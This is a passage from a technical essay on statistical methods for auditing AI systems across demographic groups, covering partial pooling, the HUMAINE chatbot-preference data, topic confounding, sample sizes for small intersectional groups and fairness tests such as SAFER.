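In both analyses, gender alone has no clear effect, but the difference between women and men depends on race. In GRASP, Asian women were the least cohesive of the groups with significant results. In the multilevel model, East Asian women were less inclined than East Asian men to say "unsafe", while South Asian women showed the opposite tendency. If the nine Asian women in the panel included both East and South Asian women, that could help explain why they agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another.

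The GRASP analysis found no age difference, while Homan and colleagues estimated with near certainty that older raters said "unsafe" less often. Both can be right, because older and younger people may agree about which conversations are worst but differ on how bad one must be to count as unsafe. But the age data need checking, because Aroyo and colleagues count 49 Gen Z raters and 27 from Generation X or older, whereas Prabhakaran and colleagues count 34 and 42 among the same 104 people.

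The same 104 raters are in both datasets, so the agreement between the two papers is not a replication. Any accident in the raters' recruitment affects both sets of results. Neither paper tests whether the differences recur with new raters or with a new wording of the safety questions. Homan and colleagues treat the conversations as a sample, but only of conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot.

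### Partial pooling

A multilevel model can treat groups as it treats raters, as draws from a common distribution. Suppose the groups' true differences from the overall average follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and individual raters within a group vary with standard deviation s. The average of n raters then has a sampling variance of s²/n. The best estimate of the group's true difference combines two pieces of information, the group's own data and the knowledge that groups typically lie within about τ of the average, and weights each by its precision. The group keeps this share of its observed difference:

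w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

With τ = 0.05 and s = 0.20, a group of 9 has a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0044), or 0.36. If its members said "unsafe" 12 percentage points less often than average, the pooled estimate of that difference would be about 4 points. A group of 95 has more data to support an unusual result, so its weight is 0.86 and it would keep about 10 of the 12 points.

An auditor would pool the gaps instead of the groups' answers. Suppose the model's average gap over many groups were 0.01, with a τ of 0.03. If the whole standard error of 0.016 for people over 55 were specific to that group, the weight would be 0.78 and their gap would shrink from 0.06 to 0.049. Pooling reduces only the noise that differs between groups. A shared template shifts the overall average too, so pooling moves every estimate towards a wrong value.

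### The case against correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that partial pooling removes most of the need for corrections such as Bonferroni's. In their view, two real groups are almost never exactly equal, so it makes little sense to base an analysis on the chance of rejecting exact equality. They care more about getting the direction of a difference wrong (a Type S error) or badly misjudging its size (a Type M error). Noisy estimates make both errors more likely. An analyst who moves from the whole sample to small subgroups will see larger differences simply because the standard errors are larger.

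A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around an inflated estimate without changing the estimate, whereas pooling changes the estimate itself. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a programme for premature and low-birthweight infants at eight sites. Ordinary intervals excluded a zero effect at seven sites, and Bonferroni intervals did so at five. Their multilevel model instead pulled the eight estimates towards one another, on the reasoning that results at any seven sites are informative about the eighth.

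Pooling also makes it harder to declare a difference. The pooled estimate is w times the observed difference, while its standard deviation is √w times the original standard error. A 95 per cent interval therefore excludes zero only if the observed difference is at least 1.96/√w standard errors. This threshold is 3.27 for the group of 9, about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for 46 tests, and 2.12 for the group of 95, hardly stricter than no correction. The formula doesn't include the number of groups, but the threshold rises as the true differences between groups get smaller, which is what an auditor would want when most apparent differences are noise.

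This argument does not cover the estimates by Homan and colleagues, even though their model is Bayesian and multilevel. They pooled raters and conversations, but gave each demographic term a separate coefficient with a fixed prior. Gelman (2008) wrote in an online discussion that researchers who do not use partial pooling do have to worry about multiple comparisons. The intersectional model has seven extra effects for women, one for each racial group other than White. If none of these effects were real and the estimates were independent, at least one would look as strong as the effect for East Asian women about 18 per cent of the time.

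A rough pooling of the gender differences across all eight racial groups, based on the published intervals, gives an estimated τ of about 0.25. Pooling shrinks the difference between East Asian women and men from −0.52 to about −0.13, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.25. The difference between South Asian women and men shrinks from 0.69 to about 0.47, and its interval still excludes zero. Before pooling, the extra effect for East Asian women was the only one of the seven whose interval excluded zero, but after pooling, the evidence for a gender difference is stronger among South Asian raters.

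### What pooling cannot promise

The weight depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a study with few groups. The table gives the share of each group's observed difference that remains if s is 0.20.

| Standard deviation between groups (τ) | Group of 9 | Group of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 86% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 96% |

With ten groups of ten raters and a true τ of 0.05, a simple estimate of τ would be zero about one time in five, and the estimated differences between groups would then all be zero. A Bayesian model avoids this by averaging over plausible values of τ, but which values are plausible then depends largely on the prior. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more heavily on the model. An auditor should therefore report the pooled estimates under several priors.

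Pooling does not guarantee an error rate either. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested this on 201,600 simulated datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, some of which had the same true average. They compared every pair of groups and counted a false positive whenever the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two groups with the same true average excluded zero. Stronger pooling produced fewer false positives but missed more true differences. With weak to moderate pooling, even slightly unequal group sizes could push the family-wise error rate above 5 per cent.

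Pooling pulls the estimates for small groups further toward the average, which can create apparent differences between groups of unequal size. Suppose a group of 9 and a group of 95 both truly lie 0.10 below the average. With the weights of 0.36 and 0.86, their estimates will average −0.036 and −0.086, an apparent difference of 0.05 when the true difference is zero. The interval for that difference would exclude zero about 11 per cent of the time. DICES-350 also has unequal groups, including 16 Black women and 7 Black men.

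Pooling distorts the estimate most for a small group that really is different. If nine raters represent a population that says "unsafe" 20 points less often than average, the pooled estimate of that difference will average only 7 points, and its interval will exclude zero less than half as often as an unpooled one. Under the normal distribution, a group four standard deviations from the average is almost impossible, so the model attributes most of its difference to chance. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, would shrink an extreme group's estimate less if the group's own data were precise enough, but with nine raters it may not help much. The auditor therefore reports such a group's views as close to the majority's mainly because she asked so few of its members, so she should publish the unpooled estimate and the number of raters next to the pooled one.

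If she also needs a stated error rate, she can combine the two analyses. She shuffles the raters' profiles as in GRASP, fits the pooled model to each shuffled dataset, and sets her threshold from the largest standardised group differences, as Rahul and colleagues did with their simulations. Fitting the full model a thousand times may be impractical, since Homan and colleagues' largest models took days to run without parallel computing. But if everyone has rated the same conversations, as in DICES-350, she can average each rater's ratings and apply the pooling formula to the group means, which takes seconds.

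## Twenty-two strata of users comparing chatbots

In DICES-350, 104 people judged the same 350 conversations. HUMAINE instead has more than 20,000 people, most of whom judged one conversation each, on a topic they chose. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used it to measure how far people of different ages, ethnic groups and political affiliations disagree about which chatbot is better. All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. It has a commercial interest in showing that unrepresentative samples mislead, but it has published the data, so others can check the results.

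### 23,978 comparisons

The study covers 28 chatbots and 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited people for 22 strata, each defined by country and one attribute. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were also three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Participants sent each message to two anonymous chatbots at once. After at least three rounds, they chose the better chatbot or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

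The 119,890 judgments come from 23,978 comparisons with five judgments each, so at least 97 per cent of participants made exactly one comparison. Nearly every comparison involves a new person, topic and set of answers, so an analyst who counts comparisons instead of judgments hardly has to worry about pseudoreplication. A difference between groups that is clear in these data should recur with new users and the topics they bring.

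There are far fewer comparisons for any one chatbot. Petrova and colleagues report 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per stratum, and each comparison involves two of the 28 chatbots, so a chatbot appears in about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum on average. These averages may be too high, because 22 strata of at least 1,848 comparisons would add up to more than 40,000, far above the actual total. Either some comparisons belong to several strata, or Petrova and colleagues counted the two conversations in each comparison separately, in which case a chatbot would appear half as often.

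### Wins, ties and losses

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models, has no place for ties. The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model adds one. If η is the first chatbot's advantage for a particular participant, the three probabilities are

P(win) = exp(η)/Z

P(tie) = ν/Z

P(loss) = exp(−η)/Z

where Z = exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν. The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Two evenly matched chatbots tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so the overall tie rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a ν of about 0.22. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of comparisons were ties, which corresponds to about 3.7.

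The advantage depends on both the chatbots and the participant:

η = θ₁ − θ₂ + (u₁ − u₂)/√3

Here θ is a chatbot's baseline skill, and u is the sum of adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three attributes on the same scale as that of one.

The adjustments for each attribute share a heterogeneity scale, τ. The statistical model draws each adjustment from a standard normal distribution, subtracts the average over the groups and multiplies the result by τ. If τ for age is close to zero, all age groups rank the chatbots alike. The model estimates τ from the data and an Exponential(12) prior, which has a mean of about 0.08 and puts 95 per cent of its probability below 0.25. This is partial pooling, as in the previous section, and the model learns the amount separately for each attribute.

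Suppose chatbot A has a baseline skill of 0.30 and chatbot B 0.10. For a participant under 35, A's adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics are 0.08, 0.02 and −0.02, and B's are −0.08, 0 and 0. The sums are 0.08 and −0.08, so

η = 0.20 + 0.16/√3 = 0.292

With ν at 0.22, A wins with probability 0.58, ties with probability 0.10 and loses with probability 0.32. For a participant over 55 with the age adjustments reversed and everything else the same, η is 0.108 and the probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Age adjustments of a size typical under the prior therefore change A's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

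### Weighting the groups to the population

Small groups, such as Black people in the UK, make up a larger share of a balanced sample than of the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group's estimate by its share of the population. For each chatbot, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments for each attribute with these weights, divide by √3 and add the result to the baseline skill. They then calculate the chatbot's expected points from playing each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

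The correction is small when groups differ little. Suppose a chatbot's age adjustments are 0.08, 0 and −0.08, and the three age groups make up 28, 33 and 39 per cent of adults. The weighted average is −0.009, which lowers the chatbot's skill by only 0.005.

Post-stratification can correct only for the attributes it includes. People over 55 who do paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than others their age, and weighting by age will not correct for that. The paper describes the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

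### Rank shifts between groups that agree

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues took the absolute difference between each chatbot's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups, so they conclude that age divides users most.

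An average of absolute differences is above zero even if all groups agree, for the same reason that small groups looked too far from the models in OpinionQA. With 160 comparisons and 10 per cent ties, a chatbot's skill in one stratum has a standard error of about

1/√(0.9 × 160) = 0.083

Suppose the skills of the 28 chatbots follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that a chatbot one standard deviation above the average wins 62 per cent of its decided comparisons with an average one. If an auditor ranked the chatbots separately in each stratum, each chatbot's rank would differ from its true overall rank by about two places on average, even without any disagreement between strata. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the average difference would be a little over one place.

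Partial pooling lowers this baseline by an unknown amount. Petrova and colleagues report neither the shift for shuffled groups nor their estimates of τ, so readers cannot tell how much of the 2.8 is noise. An auditor could calculate a baseline from the published data by shuffling the age labels within each country, refitting the statistical model and recording the average shift. Keeping every participant's age and pair of chatbots and simulating new outcomes with the age adjustments set to zero would be even better, because each stratum had its own tournament, in which an algorithm picked the pairs with the least predictable outcomes.

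The contrast between age and the other attributes is better evidence than the 2.8, because sampling noise affects all three attributes. However, pooling exaggerates the contrast. If τ is larger for age, the statistical model removes less of the noise from the age groups' estimates.

Age also divided users most in an earlier release with 27 chatbots and 21,352 comparisons. *HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's announcement on Hugging Face, described disagreement as high between age groups, moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. In the later paper, with about 12 per cent more comparisons, politics ranks slightly above ethnicity, so the order of the two smaller effects is evidently uncertain. The larger effect of age is more stable, but the two releases probably share most of their data, so the second is not a replication. According to the announcement, the differences between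 groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

### First among the young, fifth among the old

The paper's main example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. It is encouraging that the rank drops with age in both countries, but the researchers picked this example from 28 chatbots after seeing the results.

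Ranks also exaggerate small differences between chatbots that perform similarly, and Magistral's credible interval largely overlaps those of Grok 3 and Grok 4. If the top five chatbots were equally good, the one that came first in one group would come fifth in another one time in five. Comparing expected points between the two age groups, with an interval for the difference, would show whether Magistral's fall is large enough to matter.

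Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, reused a later version of the HUMAINE data. They measure disagreement as the chance that two groups, drawn in proportion to their numbers of votes, prefer different chatbots from a given pair. They report substantial disagreement among ethnic groups and among political groups, again without a baseline for noise.

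Their figures for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) show how little this measure reflects the size of a disagreement. For one pair of models, a majority of the English-language group's 54 comparisons favoured Claude Opus 4, while majorities in the Chinese, Polish and Russian groups, which had 32 comparisons between them, favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reported reversal rate of 46.7 per cent is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), which would be the same whether the majorities were narrow or overwhelming. The Chinese majority rests on five comparisons.

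Khalaf and colleagues also provide some evidence that the differences recur in new data. They chose a mix of chatbots to protect the worst-served group, and that group's results improved on votes they had set aside. The evidence is weak because mixing several chatbots also reduced overfitting in general.

### Older users declare more ties

Participants aged 18 to 34 declared an overall tie in 9.7 per cent of comparisons, and those over 55 did so in 12.5 per cent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. If each age group made 4,400 comparisons, roughly two strata's worth, the difference is about four standard errors. With half as many comparisons, it is about three.

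Differences in the pairings can't explain it either. In the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, the tie rate is highest for evenly matched chatbots, and with a ν of 0.22 it cannot exceed 9.9 per cent. Older participants must have a higher ν, but the model gives every group the same one. A few extra ties shrink a group's estimated differences in skill by only about 3 per cent.

Ties on practical usefulness rose with age, from 32 to 39 per cent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell chatbots apart on this measure, but older users may also have asked questions that both chatbots answered equally well.

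### When each group brings its own prompts

The same doubt applies to the rankings. Suppose everyone, whatever their age, prefers chatbot A in 65 per cent of conversations about hobbies and 45 per cent of conversations about health. If hobbies make up 60 per cent of younger people's conversations, A wins

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.57

of their comparisons. If hobbies make up 30 per cent of older people's conversations, A wins 0.51 of theirs. The age groups appear to differ by six percentage points although their tastes are identical. HUMAINE's statistical model has no term for topic, so it would attribute the difference to age.

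*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which describes the conversations that Elle later used, found that older people discussed elections and travel with chatbots more than younger people did. Of all the associations between topics and users' attributes, 11 per cent were significant at the 1 per cent level, where chance would produce about 1 per cent. Still, people from different backgrounds had many topics in common.

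Whether this matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know which chatbot its older customers will like best should let them bring their own topics, because they will do so as customers. But HUMAINE can't establish that older people prefer different answers to the same question. It has about one conversation per person, so hardly anyone judged several topics, and its design never gives two people the same conversation to judge.

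Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding, because a trait of the user affects both the prompt and the preference. They showed this by training reward models on the choices of two simulated kinds of user, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about harmlessness. When each kind of user saw only prompts that matched their own concern, the reward models predicted their choices on the other kind of prompt with just under 55 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance. Accuracy improved as the two kinds of user shared more prompts.

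The overlap in HUMAINE is better than in that extreme case, because some topics are probably common to all ages. Health was the largest subject, at 12.9 per cent of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 has already labelled every conversation by subject, so an auditor could add topic adjustments to the statistical model and see how much τ for age shrinks. The 2025 announcement lists this kind of analysis as future work. It would be worth doing, but the labels are coarse. "Health" might cover both a 25-year-old asking about training for a race and a 70-year-old asking about combining two medicines.

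### Combinations that cancel out

The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that age makes the same difference to Democrats as to Republicans. Suppose a chatbot is unusually popular with young Democrats and older Republicans, and equally unpopular with young Republicans and older Democrats. If the four groups are the same size, the chatbot's average adjustment is zero for both age groups and both parties. The statistical model would then show no disagreement, although all four groups have strong views.

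Petrova and colleagues checked the assumption in an appendix. For each pair of attributes, they calculated the share of variance in tie rates across combinations of groups that the sum of the two separate effects left unexplained. This interaction share ranged from 7 per cent for age and politics in the US to 50 per cent for politics and ethnicity in the UK. They concluded that some combinations have preference patterns of their own, but kept the additive model because it is easier to interpret and data on three-way combinations are sparse.

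The shares are weak evidence of interactions, because noise alone can produce larger ones. In a table of three age groups and four ethnic groups with equal cells and no real differences, the expected share is about

(3 − 1)(4 − 1) / (3 × 4 − 1) = 6/11 = 0.55

All six reported shares are below the value that noise alone would produce in a table of the same size. But a low share may only mean that the separate effects are large, so it doesn't rule out interactions.

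A more basic problem is that tie rates don't show which chatbot people prefer. The four groups in the example could all declare ties in 10 per cent of comparisons and still disagree about which chatbot won the rest. To test the additive assumption, the researchers would have to add interaction terms to the chatbots' skills and check whether these improve predictions for new participants.

### Crossing prompts with groups

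An auditor can separate differences in taste from differences in topic by having both age groups judge the same prompts. She collects prompts from people under 35 and people over 55, generates both chatbots' answers in advance, and randomly assigns the prompts, with their answers, to judges from each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call such random assignment the gold standard. The table shows chatbot A's share of wins under two explanations of the six-point difference.

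| Who wrote the prompts | Who judges the answers | If only topics differ | If only tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | Under 35 | 57% | 57% |
| Under 35 | Over 55 | 57% | 51% |
| Over 55 | Under 35 | 51% | 57% |
| Over 55 | Over 55 | 51% | 51% |

HUMAINE provides only the first and last rows, in which the two explanations give the same results. The middle rows distinguish the two explanations and can also reveal a mixture of them, for example if older judges differ from younger ones only on prompts that older people wrote.

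Suppose 500 people, half from each age group, judge 20 prompts each, so that ten people from each group judge each of 500 prompts. This takes 10,000 comparisons, fewer than half as many as HUMAINE. If the difference between the age groups varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and individuals' general leaning towards one chatbot varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average age difference is

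√(0.15²/500 + 2 × 0.10²/250 + 2 × 0.225/5,000) = 0.015

where 0.225 is the variance of a single result scored 1, ½ or 0. A true difference of six points would be about four standard errors from zero.

This covers only one pair of chatbots, and 28 chatbots form 378 pairs. The auditor would have to concentrate on a few pairs, such as Magistral and Gemini, whose ranks moved in opposite directions with age. Shared prompts also make the task less natural. A judge may not know what matters to someone else asking about a medical condition, and can read a longer conversation but not steer it. Having each person also judge a few of their own prompts would show how much sharing prompts changes the results.

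Such data can be collected on a large scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a preference dataset where at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant completed 26 conversations. With repeated judgments by the same people on shared prompts, an auditor can estimate separate variances for people, prompts and groups, which HUMAINE's design does not allow.

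## Small and intersectional groups: what the data can and cannot detect

Petrova and colleagues set recruitment targets for Black people in the UK and for people over 55 in the UK, but not for Black people over 55. Intersectional groups like this one, which are defined by two or more attributes, are usually small in a survey. Five ethnic groups, two genders, three age groups and four levels of education form 5 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 120 combinations, or cells. A survey of 2,400 people has 20 people per cell on average, but cell sizes vary widely. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 4 per cent of the population, 30 per cent of people are over 55, 15 per cent have a postgraduate degree, and these attributes are unrelated. The survey will include about two women in all three categories.

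Adding attributes quickly multiplies the number of subgroups, leaving fewer people in each. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before including age. Large datasets also have small subgroups. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the median subgroup contained 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, contained 30.

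Few developers check whether their samples are large enough. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks involved any statistical testing. It recommends that developers report a benchmark's sample size and justify its statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size.

### How many people a difference needs

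Suppose an auditor asks n people in each of two groups a yes-or-no question, and the true shares answering yes are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

The result is significant at the 5 per cent level if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all surveys would miss it. For 80 per cent power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference δ must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

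n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

To detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people per group. A Bonferroni correction for 60 groups raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.34 standard errors and the required sample to about 860 people per group. If she is comparing a group with a language model whose answers she can sample almost without limit, only the group's variance matters, and about 200 people are enough for a single test.

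The same formula gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with 80 per cent power. For the nine White men in DICES-350 and the other 95 raters, on a single question that splits people evenly, it is

2.80 × 0.5 × √(1/9 + 1/95) = 0.49

The panel can reliably detect only gaps of about 49 percentage points or more on a single conversation. Averaging over all 350 conversations lowers this threshold to about 20 points, if raters' individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.20.

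Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, extend the formula to groups of unequal size and to a tolerance other than zero. If a share f of the total sample comes from group 1, the total sample has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/f + σ₂²/(1 − f)]/(δ − t)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations within the groups and t is the tolerance. The total is smallest when the auditor samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation. In their example, a model predicts high incomes for 35 per cent of Black and 44 per cent of White Americans, and detecting this difference takes 855 people, split almost equally. Black people make up 7 per cent of the data, so a simple random sample would have to include about 3,400 people to achieve the same power.

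The sample-size formula is slightly too cautious for the test Singh and colleagues describe. They test only whether a difference exceeds the tolerance in one direction, so they could replace 1.96 with 1.64, which would reduce the required sample by about a fifth. The size of the difference matters far more, because halving it quadruples the required sample. For a measure on which the two groups differed by only 0.003, Singh and colleagues calculate a required sample of 846,671 people.

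### Respondent error in the audit

The audit of people over 55 has so far treated the group's answers as exact. Suppose they actually come from 50 people, each of whom answered all 100 questions, and individual averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. This adds a fourth term to the variance:

0.000261 + 0.20²/50 = 0.001061

The standard error doubles from 0.016 to 0.033. The gap of 0.06 is now 1.8 standard errors instead of 3.7, the p-value rises from 0.0002 to 0.065, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.004 to 0.124. The auditor can no longer rule out that she happened to survey 50 unusually permissive people.

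More prompts hardly help, because the same 50 people answer every question and their general leanings don't average out. Even with unlimited questions, wordings and model answers, the standard error would not fall below 0.028. If the true gap is 0.06, reaching that limit would raise the chance of a significant result only from 45 to 56 per cent. Surveying 200 people instead of 50 with the same prompts would raise it to 80 per cent.

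| Respondents | Standard error, 100 questions | Standard error, 1,000 questions | Minimum detectable gap, 100 questions | The same, corrected for 60 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The earlier advice to write more questions therefore holds for large groups. Asking ten times as many questions almost halves the standard error with 1,000 respondents, but reduces it by only 2 per cent with nine.

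### Interactions

An auditor may want to know whether women over 55 have a gap that their gender and age do not explain separately. This is an interaction, and she estimates it as a difference between two differences:

(gap for women over 55 − gap for younger women) − (gap for men over 55 − gap for younger men)

If the AI system gives everyone the same answers, its average cancels out of this expression, so precision depends only on the survey. Leaving aside variation between questions, suppose N people are spread equally over the four cells and individuals vary with standard deviation s. Comparing all women with all men, each half of the sample, gives a standard error of 2s/√N. The interaction is estimated from four quarters of the sample, which gives a standard error of 4s/√N. The auditor therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the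 same size.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, so detecting them takes even more people. With s at 0.20, about 780 people are enough to detect a main effect of 0.04, but an interaction of 0.02 takes about 12,500, or 16 times as many. Unequal cell sizes make detection harder still, because the smallest cell contributes the most error. DICES-350 has only 7 Black men and 9 White men, so the gender difference among Black raters would have to differ from the one among White raters by about 34 points to be reliably detected.

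Many claims do not require a test for interaction. To show that a system diverges from the preferences of women over 55, an auditor only has to test that group's gap. She needs to test for interaction if she claims that the combination of age and gender matters beyond their separate effects.

### Why significant gaps in small groups are too large

With 50 respondents, an observed gap is significant only if it is at least 0.064. If the true gap is 0.06, every significant positive estimate overstates it. The table shows how reporting only significant results affects the average estimate.

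| Respondents | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap (true gap 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14% | 0.17 |
| 50 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.06 |

This is the Type M error that Gelman and colleagues describe. The estimate is right on average, and the error comes from selecting the significant results, unlike the small-sample bias in unsigned distances. For a true gap of 0.02 and 50 respondents, significant estimates are on average about four times too large, and about one in 19 has the wrong sign. A list of significant gaps therefore tends to make small groups look worse served than large ones even if all the true gaps are equal.

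The exaggeration also leads auditors to make follow-up studies too small. An auditor who trusts the typical significant estimate of 0.09 will plan for about 55 people to reach 80 per cent power, when a true gap of 0.06 requires 200. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the calculation on earlier audits or a pilot, which is reasonable only if the auditor chose the group for some reason other than a significant gap in its pilot. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter to the principals.

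### A test that adapts to group size

The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which can be badly wrong for a group of ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one test for large groups and another for small ones. It compares the share of a group that receives a favourable decision with the share among everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, it uses a Wald test, which divides the difference between the two shares by its estimated standard error.

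The test for smaller groups is Bayesian, with a prior that treats all combinations of favourable and unfavourable rates as equally plausible. The difference counts as significant if the middle 95 per cent of its posterior distribution excludes zero.

The table shows why the Wald test should be replaced. The results come from a model trained on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and each interval is for the difference between one group and everyone else.

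| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

If a group consists of two girls with identical predictions, those predictions have no variance, so the Wald formula treats the group's rate as known exactly. A bootstrap gives the same far too narrow interval, because every resample contains the same prediction twice. The Bayesian interval is much wider, but with two people its width depends largely on the prior. With priors based on the training data, one version of the interval shrank to between −0.240 and 0.014.

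Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed rule that flags any difference above 0.1. They trained and tested a model on 20 random splits each of the census data and COMPAS, the criminal-risk data that Cherian and Candès also analysed. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the new method gave the same answer in all of them. In a large census group, the fixed rule missed a small but significant difference. The Bayesian part of the method changed few decisions. On the census data, using the Wald test almost everywhere produced 1,159 flags across all groups and splits, and the recommended switch at 30 reduced them to 1,097.

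Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Suppose 90 per cent of people outside a group answer yes to a question. Under the Bayesian test, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot show a significantly higher rate, even if every member says yes. Ferrara and colleagues call this the no-power zone. A significantly lower rate is easier to establish, since three noes from ten people are enough. But if the group's true rate is also 90 per cent, ten people will give at least three noes 7 per cent of the time. The Bayesian test therefore does not guarantee a 5 per cent error rate for every group, although the paper describes its intervals as calibrated for any sample size. It also does not correct for testing many groups.

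*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, defines the resolution limit of fairness as the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size. The paper's charts show the smallest observed disparity that would be significant, which is smaller than the minimum detectable difference with 80 per cent power. For example, if the rate outside a group is 30 per cent, six cases among ten members would be significant, but a group whose true rate is 60 per cent would have six or more cases only 63 per cent of the time.

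### Training a model to correct only significant gaps

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses these intervals to address how a developer should handle uncertain gaps during training. It defines a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the audit with exact group answers, the interval from 0.028 to 0.092 gives a significant excess of 0.028. With 50 respondents, the interval includes zero, so the significant excess is zero even though the observed gap is unchanged.

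The accompanying training method, SAFER, adds a penalty for differences between groups to a model's usual objective. It mainly penalises the part of a difference that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, with a smooth transition at the threshold, whereas other methods penalise every observed difference. It also adds a small penalty that has no threshold. SAFER measures the evidence for a difference with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well the data fit separate rates for the group and everyone else with how well they fit one shared rate. It doesn't use the Wald statistic for this because training could lower that statistic by inflating the standard error instead of closing the gap.

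The SAFER experiments used five datasets about income, reoffending, public health insurance and credit risk, with between 32 and 285 overlapping groups. Among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess, SAFER had the lowest log loss, a measure of prediction error that weights confident mistakes most heavily, on all five datasets. On the income data its log loss was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a method that penalises all squared differences, but on the other four datasets the advantage over that method was below 0.01. The comparison also favours SAFER because SAFER trains on an approximation of the score that decides which settings qualify.

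The groups are larger on average than the paper suggests. It reports an average of 20 training examples per group in the income data, but this is the total number of examples divided by the number of groups. Each person belongs to 15 overlapping groups, so the true average is close to 300, although many of the most narrowly defined groups are certainly tiny.

German Credit, with 500 training examples, best illustrates the harm of acting on noise. A model trained without any fairness penalty had an average of only 0.3 significant differences among 31 groups. When the researchers removed SAFER's threshold and strongly penalised differences for which there was hardly any evidence, log loss rose from 0.53 to 0.69, the value for a model that gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance.

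The researchers also generated data with known gaps between groups. The model correctly identified 70 per cent of positive cases in the unfair groups and 85 per cent in the reference group.

| Generated groups | True gap | Average number of positive cases | Groups with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 105 | 7% |
| Unfair, smallest | −0.15 | 6 | 11% |
| Unfair, medium | −0.15 | 34 | 45% |
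| Unfair, large | −0.15 | 204 | 98% |

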